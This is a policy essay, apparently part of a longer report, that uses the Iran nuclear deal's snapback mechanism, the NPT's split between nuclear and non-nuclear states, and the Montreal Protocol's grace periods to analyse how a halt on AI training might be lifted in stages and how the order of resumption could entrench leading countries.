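The parties to the 2015 Iran nuclear deal agreed in advance on the order of sanctions relief, and tied the largest step to physical changes that inspectors could check. In gene research, by contrast, each government loosened its rules when it saw fit.

### The bargain and its timetable

Nuclear fuel and nuclear weapons can both use uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. Centrifuges enrich uranium, meaning they raise that share, by spinning it as a gas. Most power reactors need fuel with less than 5% uranium-235, and weapons need about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce either, so other governments feared that Iran's civilian programme would let it build a bomb quickly. In 2006 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear activities, and it imposed sanctions when Iran didn't.

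On 14 July 2015, Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the others agreed to lift nuclear-related sanctions. Six days later the Security Council endorsed the deal unanimously, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

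*Annex V* of the deal, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), sets out the order of events for implementation and lists four main days after the signing. *Iran Nuclear Timeline* (2018), a guide by the law firm Arent Fox, gives the latest possible dates for the last two.

| Day | Trigger | Who certified it | What Iran had to do | What the others were due to lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption Day, 18 October 2015 | A date, 90 days after the UN endorsement | Nobody | Tell the IAEA that it would apply the Additional Protocol, and start preparing | Nothing yet, but the EU and US prepared their legal acts |
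| Implementation Day, 16 January 2016 | A finding | The IAEA | Cut back its centrifuges and uranium, disable the Arak reactor core, admit inspectors | UN sanctions, EU economic and financial sanctions, US sanctions on foreign companies that dealt with Iran |
| Transition Day, 18 October 2023 | A date or a finding, whichever came first | The IAEA, but only if the finding came first | Seek ratification of the Additional Protocol | EU sanctions aimed at weapons proliferation, including missiles; the US would also ask Congress to repeal sanctions laws |
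| Termination Day, 18 October 2025 | A date, unless UN sanctions had returned | Nobody | Nothing new | The UN's remaining restrictions and the last EU nuclear sanctions |

### The steps that released the sanctions

Iran completed the work required for Implementation Day in the 90 days after Adoption Day. The IAEA's five-page report, *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), triggered the sanctions relief. It confirms each item in Annex V, mostly in terms of things inspectors could count, weigh or seal.

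At Natanz, its main enrichment plant, Iran had kept no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1. At Fordow, a second plant built under a mountain, it had kept no more than 1,044 and removed all nuclear material. The surplus machines from Natanz were in a hall at the same site, under continuous monitoring. In one group of research centrifuges, Iranian workers had taken out the rotors and injected epoxy resin into the pipes.

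Iran had diluted its enriched uranium or sold it abroad until it had 300 kg left, in the form of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, at no more than 3.67% uranium-235. It had also removed the core vessel of the unfinished Arak reactor and filled the openings with concrete. The original reactor could have produced plutonium, the other material used in bombs. Under the deal, Iran would rebuild the reactor with foreign help, using a design that could not make weapons-grade plutonium.

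Iran could undo some of these steps more easily than others. It would have had to replace the Arak reactor vessel, but it could bring the stored centrifuges back into use as soon as it decided to ignore the seals. The other parties' concessions were even easier to reverse, since a government can restore a sanction with a signature.

The agreement dealt well with the question of who should go first, which had divided the United States and the Soviet Union over the Baruch Plan. Iran did its physical work before it got any relief. But starting on Adoption Day, the EU had to adopt a regulation and the American president had to issue waivers, both of which would take effect on Implementation Day. They took effect together when the IAEA reported that Iran had done its work. Iran could then return to the oil market, use the international financial system and bring home billions of dollars in frozen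 assets, according to The Iran Primer's *UN*.

Sanctions relief depended on a finding by inspectors, so Iran could bring it forward by working faster. Iran had less reason to hurry in removing some further equipment from Fordow, which was due within a year and brought no further sanctions relief. Amano (2017), in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on Iran*, confirms that inspectors verified this removal on 15 January 2017, a day before the deadline. The difference is consistent with the idea that rewards speed up preparation, though the work at Fordow may simply have taken longer.

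### Dates and findings as triggers

Transition Day combined the two kinds of trigger. It would arrive eight years after Adoption Day, or earlier if the IAEA reached its broader conclusion that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful activities. If the agency reached that conclusion after *f* years, the day would come at

T = min(8, f).

A finding in year six would have brought the day forward by two years. If the agency never reached the conclusion, the day would still come in year eight, so the finding could only speed up relief. If the parties had written "whichever is later", relief could not have come before year eight, and Iran might have waited for it indefinitely.

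A date protects the restricted country from an assessor who always asks for more evidence, or from rivals who pressure the assessor, while a finding protects everyone else from a country that has merely waited. Iran had reason to want a date, since the broader conclusion usually takes years.

The limits on Iran's nuclear programme also loosened in stages, and every stage depended on a date. This is the part of the deal that most resembles a rising ceiling on AI training. The periods below come from the deal as attached to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015), and most ran from Implementation Day.

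| After | What changed |
|---|---|
| 8 years | Iran could start making two advanced types of centrifuge, without their rotors |
| 8½ years | It could test up to 30 of these advanced machines |
| 10 years | The cap of 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz ended |
| 15 years | The limits of 3.67% enrichment and 300 kg ended, as did the ban on enrichment at Fordow |
| 20 years | IAEA surveillance of centrifuge rotors ended |
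| 25 years | IAEA monitoring of uranium ore concentrate ended |

The other parties expected that carrying out the deal would "progressively" give them confidence in Iran's intentions. But the limits would have expired whether or not they had gained that confidence, which is the weakness Finke sees in fixed terms. Ordinary IAEA inspections would have continued, and Iran had promised never to seek a nuclear weapon, but Iran could then have built a much larger enrichment industry.

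The UN's power to restore sanctions automatically was also due to end before the limits on Iran's uranium did. That power would have expired on Termination Day, in October 2025, but the limits ran until January 2031. For the more than five years in between, the Security Council could have enforced the limits only by passing a new resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed.

### How snapback worked

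Snapback is the automatic return of a restriction after a breach. The Security Council normally needs nine of its 15 votes to impose sanctions, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto them. Western governments feared that Russia or China would protect Iran, so the negotiators arranged for the Council to vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, instead of whether to reimpose them.

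1. A party that thought another was breaking the deal took the complaint to the Joint Commission, on which all parties sat. The commission had 15 days to settle it.
2. Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board, or both then had another 15 days. The commission had up to five more to consider the board's opinion, which was not binding.
3. If the complaining party was still dissatisfied, it could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance".
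4. The Council had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the relief. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to.
5. Unless the Council adopted that resolution, six earlier sanctions resolutions applied again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

A permanent member could use its veto in the fourth step, but only to end the relief. France alone could bring the sanctions back even if the other 14 members objected. Russia and China could not stop this by voting against the resolution or refusing to vote, because relief continued only if the resolution passed. The Council could also "decide otherwise" before the deadline, but a permanent member could veto that decision too.

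Without extensions, the whole procedure took up to 65 days. The complaining state could stop it by telling the Council that the parties had resolved the problem. Restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts that companies had signed with Iran while relief lasted, provided the work was consistent with the deal.

The procedure was lopsided because it could end only in sanctions on Iran. If the United States broke its promises, Iran could complain to the Joint Commission, but notifying the Security Council would have put Iran's own sanctions relief at risk. Its only other remedy was to stop meeting its commitments under the deal "in whole or in part".

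### From American withdrawal to snapback

The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018. President Trump objected to its expiry dates, among other things. *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano* confirmed that Iran was implementing its nuclear commitments. Trump restored American sanctions by national decision, without using the snapback procedure.

UN and EU sanctions remained lifted, but this helped Iran much less than before. The American sanctions covered by the deal targeted people and companies outside the United States, so their return threatened European and Asian firms that bought Iranian oil or handled payments. One party could therefore undo much of the relief that the others still offered.

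Iran then exceeded the limits step by step and stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. By June 2025, it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026).

This far exceeded the deal's limit of 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride. That amount contains about 203 kg of uranium, of which 3.67%, or 7.4 kg, is uranium-235. The later stock contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, about 35 times as much. It was also much closer to weapons grade. Natural uranium has about 140 other atoms for each atom of uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 3.67% has 26, and uranium enriched to 60% has two for every three atoms of uranium-235, so little separation remains. France's ambassador to the UN said in September 2026 that the stock amounted to more than ten "significant quantities", the IAEA's term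 for an amount that might be enough to make a bomb.

In August 2020 the United States tried to use snapback against Iran. The American ambassador argued that Resolution 2231 explicitly gave her country this right, and that its withdrawal from the deal didn't matter (Craft, 2020, *The United States has an explicit right to initiate snapback*). The resolution does list the United States as a participant, and it has no rule for participants that leave. Other Council members did not accept the argument, and UN sanctions stayed lifted for another five years.

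When Transition Day came in October 2023, the EU and the United Kingdom kept the sanctions they had been due to lift, because Iran was in breach of the deal. The date had arrived without any finding in Iran's favour. Although the Europeans had promised to lift the sanctions on that date, in practice they also required compliance.

In June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations, and Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started snapback in late August. On 19 September, the Security Council resolution to continue sanctions relief got four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions (Mishra 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). It needed nine votes in favour to pass, so it failed without a veto.

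China and Russia proposed extending the deal for six months to allow more talks, but the Council rejected the proposal by the same vote on 26 September, according to Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025). UN sanctions returned the next day, three weeks before Termination Day.

The end date probably influenced that timing. To complete the 30-day procedure before 18 October, the Europeans had to notify the Council by about 18 September. If they had waited, they would have lost the power to restore sanctions without a new vote. If the snapback power had lasted until inspectors were satisfied, the Europeans could have given negotiations more time at less risk.

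### Sanctions that nobody could agree to monitor

Russia and China deny that the sanctions returned. In a Council debate in March 2026, Russia's ambassador argued that the Americans and Europeans had lost the right to use snapback by committing violations themselves, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. Russia also maintains that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, closing the Council's file on Iran, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Western members reply that sanctions had already returned by then, which under the resolution's terms prevented that expiry.

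Snapback allowed UN sanctions on Iran to return without a veto, but it did not remove the veto over the bodies that monitor them. The old sanctions committee formally exists again, but in September 2026 it still had no chair and could do no work, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). Russia and China had also rejected eight candidates for its panel of experts. On 17 September, 11 Security Council members voted to extend the panel's mandate, but Russia and China vetoed the extension. Countries that accept snapback apply the sanctions, but Russia and China, two of the largest economies Iran could trade with, do not recognise them.

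The dispute over inspections was no closer to a solution in late 2026. A new war broke out on 28 February, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). On 9 September, the IAEA's board voted 23–3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Council action as unlikely because Russia and China opposed reporting Iran.

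Iranian officials say inspections can resume as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. At the IAEA board's meeting in November, Iran, Russia and China added that military attacks and threats must end first. The United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom said there that progress depended on Iran letting inspectors back in, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. By then, inspectors had been unable to account for the highly enriched uranium for about 18 months. Each side again wants the other to go first, and they no longer have a shared document setting the order.

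### Why milestone-based relief worked and then failed

The exchange of January 2016 worked. Within three months, Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium and put much of its enrichment capacity into monitored storage, and it received sanctions relief the day inspectors confirmed this. The milestones were physical, both sides knew in advance what counted as completion, and relief didn't require another round of negotiations. The IAEA reported that Iran kept to the nuclear limits after receiving relief.

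The deal was much weaker at keeping the exchange in place. It gave the Security Council a strong response to an Iranian breach, but Iran had almost no response to an American one except to break the limits itself. Doing so made the underlying danger worse and eventually led the Europeans, who had kept more of their promises than Washington had, to end the relief.

Snapback was also all-or-nothing. Any breach that the complaining state called significant brought back all six resolutions, and Iran had warned from the start that it might then abandon its commitments altogether. This may be one reason the Europeans waited until 2025, four years after Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, though they also hoped to revive the deal through talks. Smaller, graduated penalties might have let them respond sooner.

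Better drafting might not have saved the deal. A government that wants to leave an agreement can usually do so, and no clause in the JCPOA could have made a later American president value it. But the drafters could have given governments more to lose by leaving, or at least given Iran a response that didn't involve more uranium.

### What changes when the release is AI training

In 2016 the other parties eased restrictions on Iran's trade and money, which they could later reimpose. After a halt on AI training, the parties would be allowing the restricted activity itself. Restoring the ceiling would stop a country's next training run, but the country would keep every model it had already trained. Officials could order the weights deleted, but they could hardly prove that no copy survived, and researchers would still know which methods had worked.

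The Iranian case shows a milder form of the same problem. Snapback restored the UN's sanctions but did not remove the 440.9 kg of uranium or what Iranian engineers had learned by producing it. Iran can at least dilute its uranium again, as it did before Implementation Day, and producing more requires a factory, whereas a person can copy an AI model onto a disk.

A snapback for AI training would also have to act much faster than the JCPOA's, which allowed 65 days for a complaint. In that time, 100,000 H100s running at full speed could complete five training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Runs would probably have to stop while the parties were still arguing about the breach.

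Another difference is that under the JCPOA, many states gave relief to Iran, and none of them was waiting for relief itself. In a staggered resumption, a country still waiting would lose ground each time a rival reached a milestone. It would therefore have a reason to dispute the finding that the rival had reached it, whereas the EU had no such reason to dispute the finding on Iran in January 2016.

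Israel's position was closer to that of the waiting country. It regarded Iran's programme as a threat, had no seat on the Joint Commission and no vote on the milestones, and attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The JCPOA could bind only its participants. A schedule for AI training would have the same gap if it left out a state that felt threatened by it and could attack a data centre.

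## How the order of resumption can entrench the leaders

Entrenchment occurs when the rules preserve an advantage after the reason for it has gone. A state may accept a late place in the schedule if it expects the disadvantage to end, but it has much less reason to accept rules that could keep it behind for good.

Suppose country A restarts training in 2031 and country B has to wait because thieves could easily steal a model from its data centres. B fixes this in 2033, but the rules hold it back until 2036. For the first two years A has a head start with a safety reason behind it, and for the next three it has an entrenched advantage. If the reason disappears at time *r* and the restriction at time *e*, entrenchment lasts for

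max(0, e − r).

A may stay ahead even after 2036, when the rules no longer keep B behind, because AI helps people build better AI.

### How rules preserve a lead

Conditions that apply equally to every country can still shut out poorer ones if they are expensive to meet. If inspectors, testers and secure buildings cost each country $2 billion a year, that would be 0.01% of a $20 trillion economy but 2% of a $100 billion one. The expense may be justified, since a stolen model is dangerous whether it came from a rich country or a poor one. But the conditions start to entrench richer countries when poorer ones find a cheaper way to be equally safe, such as sharing a secure data centre, and the rules still require each country to have its own.

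The leading states are also likely to write the tests. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a proposal to put American and Chinese inspectors inside frontier AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code and records of computation. This arrangement is fair to both countries because each can inspect the other's laboratories. But if the same inspectors later judged a Brazilian laboratory, they would learn its methods without Brazil learning anything in return.

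A test can also favour methods its authors already use. The MIRI draft would limit developers of medium-sized runs to an approved list of methods, and the first methods on the list would probably come from American and Chinese laboratories. Once the leaders have passed the test, they lose little by making it harder for newcomers.

During the halt, companies with approved models can keep selling them while nobody may train a competitor. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes a stopgap option in which companies would use all their computing power to run models for outside customers. Under the hardwired pause, some permitted chips would have an approved model built into their circuits, so a customer who wanted a different model would have to buy new hardware. Three Berkeley academics who worked on that proposal warn in Mint, an Indian newspaper, that developers could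 become "privileged monopolists" unless regulation prevents it.

A company that saved $20 billion of profit a year for five years during the halt would have $100 billion to spend on chips and staff when training resumed, while a newcomer would have had nothing to sell and so no profits to save. The Berkeley academics also suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could openly use training chips for declared work. Researchers from countries without a frontier company could keep up their skills there, if the rules admitted them.

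The most direct way to preserve a ranking is to set each country's ceiling at the level it has already reached.

### Two ways to freeze

Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. At the four-month doubling time used earlier, that lead means American models can handle tasks about 3.4 times as long. Suppose that when a halt begins, A's best model can do 16-hour tasks, B is seven months behind A, and C is two years behind.

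In a freeze in place, each country stays at its own level. Under a catch-up ceiling, B and C may keep training until they reach A's level, and no country may go beyond it. The table assumes that B and C catch up at the old pace.

| Country | When the halt begins | Freeze in place, at any later date | Catch-up ceiling, after 1 year | Catch-up ceiling, after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
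| B | 4.8 hours | 4.8 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| C | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 16 hours |

If the limits ended for everyone after five years, the freeze in place would leave A with its full lead of seven months over B and two years over C, even if safety research had removed every reason for the halt. With a catch-up ceiling, all three would restart with equally capable models, though not with equal numbers of chips. C might take more than two years to reach A's level if it had few chips, or less if it could copy A's methods.

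A freeze in place is easier to check than a catch-up ceiling, because inspectors can treat any large training run as a breach. Under the ceiling, they have to decide whether each run only lets a country catch up, and they can't do that with a fixed limit on computation. If methods become three times as efficient each year, then after two years C can match A with a ninth of the computation A originally used. If C used as much as A had, it would overtake A. The parties would therefore have to define the ceiling by tested capability or lower the computation limit every year.

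Catching up also gives thieves three frontier models to steal instead of one. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, catching up adds no danger because only the leader's capability matters. Someone worried mainly about losing control of the most capable system might therefore accept a catch-up ceiling, while someone worried about theft or terrorism would prefer the freeze in place.

The choice between a freeze in place and a catch-up ceiling also affects what governments do before the halt. If they know when a freeze in place will begin, each has a reason to train the largest model it can before then. A catch-up ceiling weakens that reason, because a country that misses the date can still reach the same level. Plan A takes this approach and lets other countries catch up near the frontier.

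### The two classes of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Negotiators can also prevent a rush by choosing a cutoff date that has already passed, as they did in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, and it defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and France met this definition, as did China, which had first tested a bomb in October 1964. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could not qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, however well it behaved.

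Under the treaty, all members except the five nuclear-weapon states must accept IAEA safeguards and never acquire nuclear weapons. The original members among them had to start negotiating safeguards agreements within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and each agreement had to take effect within another 18 months. The five nuclear-weapon states promised not to give anyone nuclear weapons, but the treaty doesn't require them to accept inspections.

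In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament. Unlike the duties of the states without weapons, these promises came with no deadlines or inspectors.

Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty implies that the division between states with and without nuclear weapons should end one day, but nothing in the treaty ends it. An amendment needs a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states, so any of the five can block a change to its own status. In 1995, 25 years after the treaty took effect, the parties chose to extend it indefinitely rather than for fixed periods. Fixed periods would have given the states without nuclear weapons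 regular opportunities to demand progress on disarmament before agreeing to renew.

In the UN General Assembly in June 1968, 95 states voted for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 4 voted against it and 21 abstained, according to a record published by the IAEA. Tanzania and Zambia were among the four opponents. India, Brazil, Argentina and France abstained, as did 13 African states, so African countries made up 15 of the 25 that withheld support. Of those 25, only India is still outside the treaty. Pakistan and Israel voted in favour but never joined.

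India objects that the treaty discriminates between states. After India's second round of tests in 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". Many countries that did join also want the two classes to end. A newer treaty prohibits nuclear weapons for everyone. Finke counts 95 signatories, none of which has nuclear weapons.

The treaty's defenders judge it by how far nuclear weapons have spread. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, called it "a barrier to the further proliferation of nuclear weapons" on the day it opened for signature. A few years earlier, President John F. Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have such weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty is not the only reason, because alliances and the cost of a weapons programme also held countries back. But most of the 1968 sceptics eventually decided that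 joining an unequal treaty was better for them than staying out.

The record on disarmament is mixed. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90% of them American or Russian. The Cold War peak was roughly 70,000. But the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and a call for the two countries to negotiate a successor disappeared from the draft of that year's NPT review conference.

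The conference failed anyway, as the reviews in 2015 and 2022 had. Seth Shelden of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons blamed the nuclear-armed states and some of their allies for "frustrating disarmament efforts, expanding arsenals and provoking proliferation", Geo News reported. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) instead describes a deadlock over a single regional issue, Iran. If Goodman is right, we can learn little about the two classes from the failure. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) finds continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the original bargain.

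A similar cut-off for AI would probably cause more resentment, because an approved AI model could earn money and help its owner design a better one, which a warhead can't do. The NPT could also offer reactors to countries that gave up bombs. Frontier AI has no such clear division between civilian and military technology, since a general-purpose model that helps a hospital might also help a weapons laboratory.

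### Fewer countries at the frontier

Some people would accept a degree of entrenchment because the total risk grows with the number of states that can train dangerous systems. A small group is also easier to inspect, and its members can agree more quickly on how to respond to an accident.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The United States and its allies could carry out frontier training in a joint project, and other states would join the agreement mainly to get access to chips.

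A certificate is fairer than a cut-off date because a country can earn one by improving its rules. But membership of the joint project depends on being an American ally, so a neutral country with excellent regulation might never reach the frontier, however safe it became. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a similar split for MAGIC, with "broad participation in the moratorium, but narrow participation in the most advanced research". They expect countries outside the research to join anyway for the economic benefits and greater safety.

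Excluded states might instead stay out or cheat. India and Pakistan built nuclear weapons outside the NPT. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, reversed its decision, and left in 2003, though many members don't recognise its departure. Only a few countries stayed out or left, but they weakened the treaty for their neighbours and rivals. A country outside an AI halt could weaken it even more if companies and researchers moved there.

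For now, a state would find this hard without foreign chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-speed memory those chips need, and that a secret factory can't currently produce frontier AI chips. An excluded state would have to smuggle chips or use those it already had.

This affects how much compensation the state could demand. Suppose it values a successful frontier programme at 100 and the programme would cost 5. If it has a 10% chance of success without foreign chips, staying out is worth

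0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5.

Any package worth more than 5 should persuade the country to join. If it could get enough chips to raise its chance to 50%, the package would have to be worth more than 45. Chip controls thus reduce what a country must be offered to accept exclusion, but the bargain may fail once the country can make its own chips. By then it may also resent having had to accept so little.

### Compensating the states that wait

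The usual proposal is benefit sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines this as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's benefits. Leading states could share access to models, revenue from AI, or the resources for developing it. They could make these benefits conditional on obeying safety rules, much as the NPT tied nuclear technology to a promise not to build bombs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that this could attract states behind the frontier.

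Access to models is the easiest benefit to provide, because a company can serve foreign customers from its existing data centres. But prices that seem low in a rich country can be high elsewhere. In early 2025, moderate use of one advanced model cost about $18 a month, which Dennis and colleagues estimated was 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices were falling quickly, but about a third of the world's people lacked reliable internet access.

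Suppliers can also withdraw access. A country that had built its hospitals and tax system around a foreign model could be worse off after losing it than if it had never used the model. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use this dependence to extract concessions. Access would be more reliable if members received copies of the model, but copies are harder to protect from theft and misuse.

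A share of revenue gives the recipient more choice, and money stays useful when technology changes. The NPT shows the danger of promising a specific technology. Article V offered cheap nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as construction, but countries later abandoned the idea. However, rich countries have a poor record of paying what they promised. In 2023 only five of the 31 countries in the OECD's aid figures exceeded the UN target of giving 0.7% of national income. Dennis and colleagues discuss a fund that would own shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends. If the recipients owned part of the fund before the halt ended, the leading states would have to seize property to break their promise, not just miss a payment.

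Existing offers to share AI's benefits are small. A US partnership pledged $100 million in 2024 to widen access to AI in developing countries, a tenth of what Dennis and colleagues thought a single training run might cost by 2027. China's government has also promised "shared benefits". Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that rivalry between the two powers strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. A developing country could play the two off against each other during a race, but it would lose that leverage if the powers agreed on a halt and offered joint terms.

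Data centres on a member's territory bring jobs, tax revenue and fast service for local users, but they give the host power only if it can use or stop the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes chips that would work only while they received a licence signal, which the issuer could withhold from chips diverted to an unauthorised country. The paper treats this idea as politically speculative because of concerns about sovereignty. If Washington or Beijing alone issued the licences, a host in Kenya would have the buildings but no say over the training. If renewing the licences also required the host's approval, the host would have a safeguard against broken promises, though it could also use that power in unrelated disputes.

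None of these benefits removes the unequal ceiling. Catch-up rights would remove it by letting a country train up to the leader's level once it met the same safety conditions. The leaders might agree to this more readily if the right covered only the old frontier, because a late starter could then not overtake them during the halt.

But if lagging states catch up during the halt, the eventual resumption could be more dangerous. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which sharing technology narrows the gap and leads a lagging state to join a race it would otherwise have avoided. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that knows it is far ahead takes more care than one whose rival is close behind. States that drew level during the halt would therefore need stronger limits on the speed of resumption than states that stayed as far apart as before. The leaders have a real safety argument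 for preserving their lead, so it is hard for anyone else to tell when they are using it as an excuse.

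## Grace periods for countries that start late

A grace period gives some countries extra time before a rule binds them fully. Negotiators have used them to bring poorer countries into treaties they might otherwise have refused. The results vary a good deal, depending mostly on how a country leaves the group given extra time and who pays for its preparations.

### Ten more years of CFCs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and it required industrialised countries to act first. Under the treaty's current text, given in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country could delay compliance by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kg of the main CFCs and halons per person a year, either when the treaty took effect for it or at any later time before 1 January 1999. It had to stay below 0.3 kg during the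 delay, which was meant only for "basic domestic needs". The article sets no income level at which a country stops qualifying, so the delay ended when the extra time ran out, in 2010 for CFCs.

The per-person limit hardly restrained large countries. For China's roughly 1.2 billion people, it allowed about 360,000 tonnes a year. China's CFC production grew from 4,500 tonnes in 1986 to 44,000 in 1996, according to *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), a history by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that investigates smuggling. The 1996 figure was still only about an eighth of the limit.

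The European Union ended most CFC production in 1995 and the United States followed in 1996, but owners of older equipment there still needed refills. CFC-12, a common type, cost $2 a kilogram in China and sold for $35 in the EU once a trader had relabelled it as recycled. American authorities estimated that smugglers brought in 7,500 to 15,000 tonnes of it in 1994–95. Industry analysts put the European black market at 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes of CFCs a year.

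The grace period was only part of the cause of the smuggling. Most of the CFCs smuggled into the United States in the early years came from Russia, which had no grace period, but smugglers declared that the shipments were on their way to Latin America or the Caribbean, where CFCs were still legal. The different deadlines therefore helped smugglers disguise CFCs even when the chemicals came from a country without a grace period. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, also blames how individual states chose to carry out the treaty.

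European factories could still legally make CFCs for developing countries' domestic needs, and traders smuggled some of this output into India through Nepal. Nepal declared imports of 420 tonnes in about a year and a half, although it used only 50 tonnes a year. The parties to the Montreal Protocol did not agree to require import and export licences until 1997, ten years after it was signed.

### The Multilateral Fund

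In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries help developing ones pay to replace ozone-depleting chemicals. The amended Article 5 says that developing countries' capacity to comply "will depend upon" this money and the transfer of technology. If a country can't comply because the help is inadequate, it may notify the treaty's secretariat, and the other parties then can't start proceedings against it until they have met and decided what to do.

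DeSombre thought in 2000 that large developing countries might still refuse to give up the chemicals, partly because the treaty had attracted them on such generous terms. They did give them up, at least officially. The fund paid China to close its CFC factories by 2007, three years early. According to *Chilling News*, from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, every country has reported phasing out CFCs apart from small exemptions, with developing countries doing so by 2007.

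Air measurements suggest that the ban was not followed everywhere. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more of one CFC per year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. A country can therefore end its grace period on time and still have factories that ignore the ban.

The fund is also short of money. During the negotiations, allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported that the treaty's expert panel had estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million, 57% of the lower estimate, and only $360 million of that is new money, according to a later allAfrica report.

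### Four timetables under the Kigali Amendment

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which sets four timetables for reducing HFCs without banning them entirely. The Ozone Secretariat describes these timetables in *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft note for the amendment's tenth anniversary.

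| Group | First limit | Last step |
|---|---|---|
| Most industrialised countries | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% cut in 2036 |
| Five countries in eastern Europe and central Asia | 5% cut in 2020 | 85% cut in 2036 |
| Most developing countries (Group 1) | Freeze in 2024 | 80% cut in 2045 |
| Ten hot countries in the Middle East and South Asia (Group 2) | Freeze in 2028 | 85% cut in 2047 |

Countries in Group 2 got the latest dates because some replacements for HFCs work less well in very hot conditions. Income did not affect which of the two groups a developing country was placed in, so Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have the same deadlines as Pakistan. A country doesn't move to an earlier timetable when it grows richer. According to *Kigali Amendment*, by the trade body EFCTC, a technology review may recommend delaying Group 2's freeze by another two years if the industries concerned grow fast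 enough.

The starting levels are generous. A Group 1 country's baseline is its average HFC use in 2020–2022 plus 65% of its baseline for an older family of coolants. If its HFC use averaged 100 units and the addition is 35, it may use 135 when the freeze begins. Governments also signed before the baseline years, so a country could raise its allowance by using more HFCs in those years. If the country in this example had averaged 130, its baseline would be 165, and its final allowance, a fifth of the baseline, would be 33 instead of 27. Announcing a freeze in place for AI would likewise encourage countries to expand before it began.

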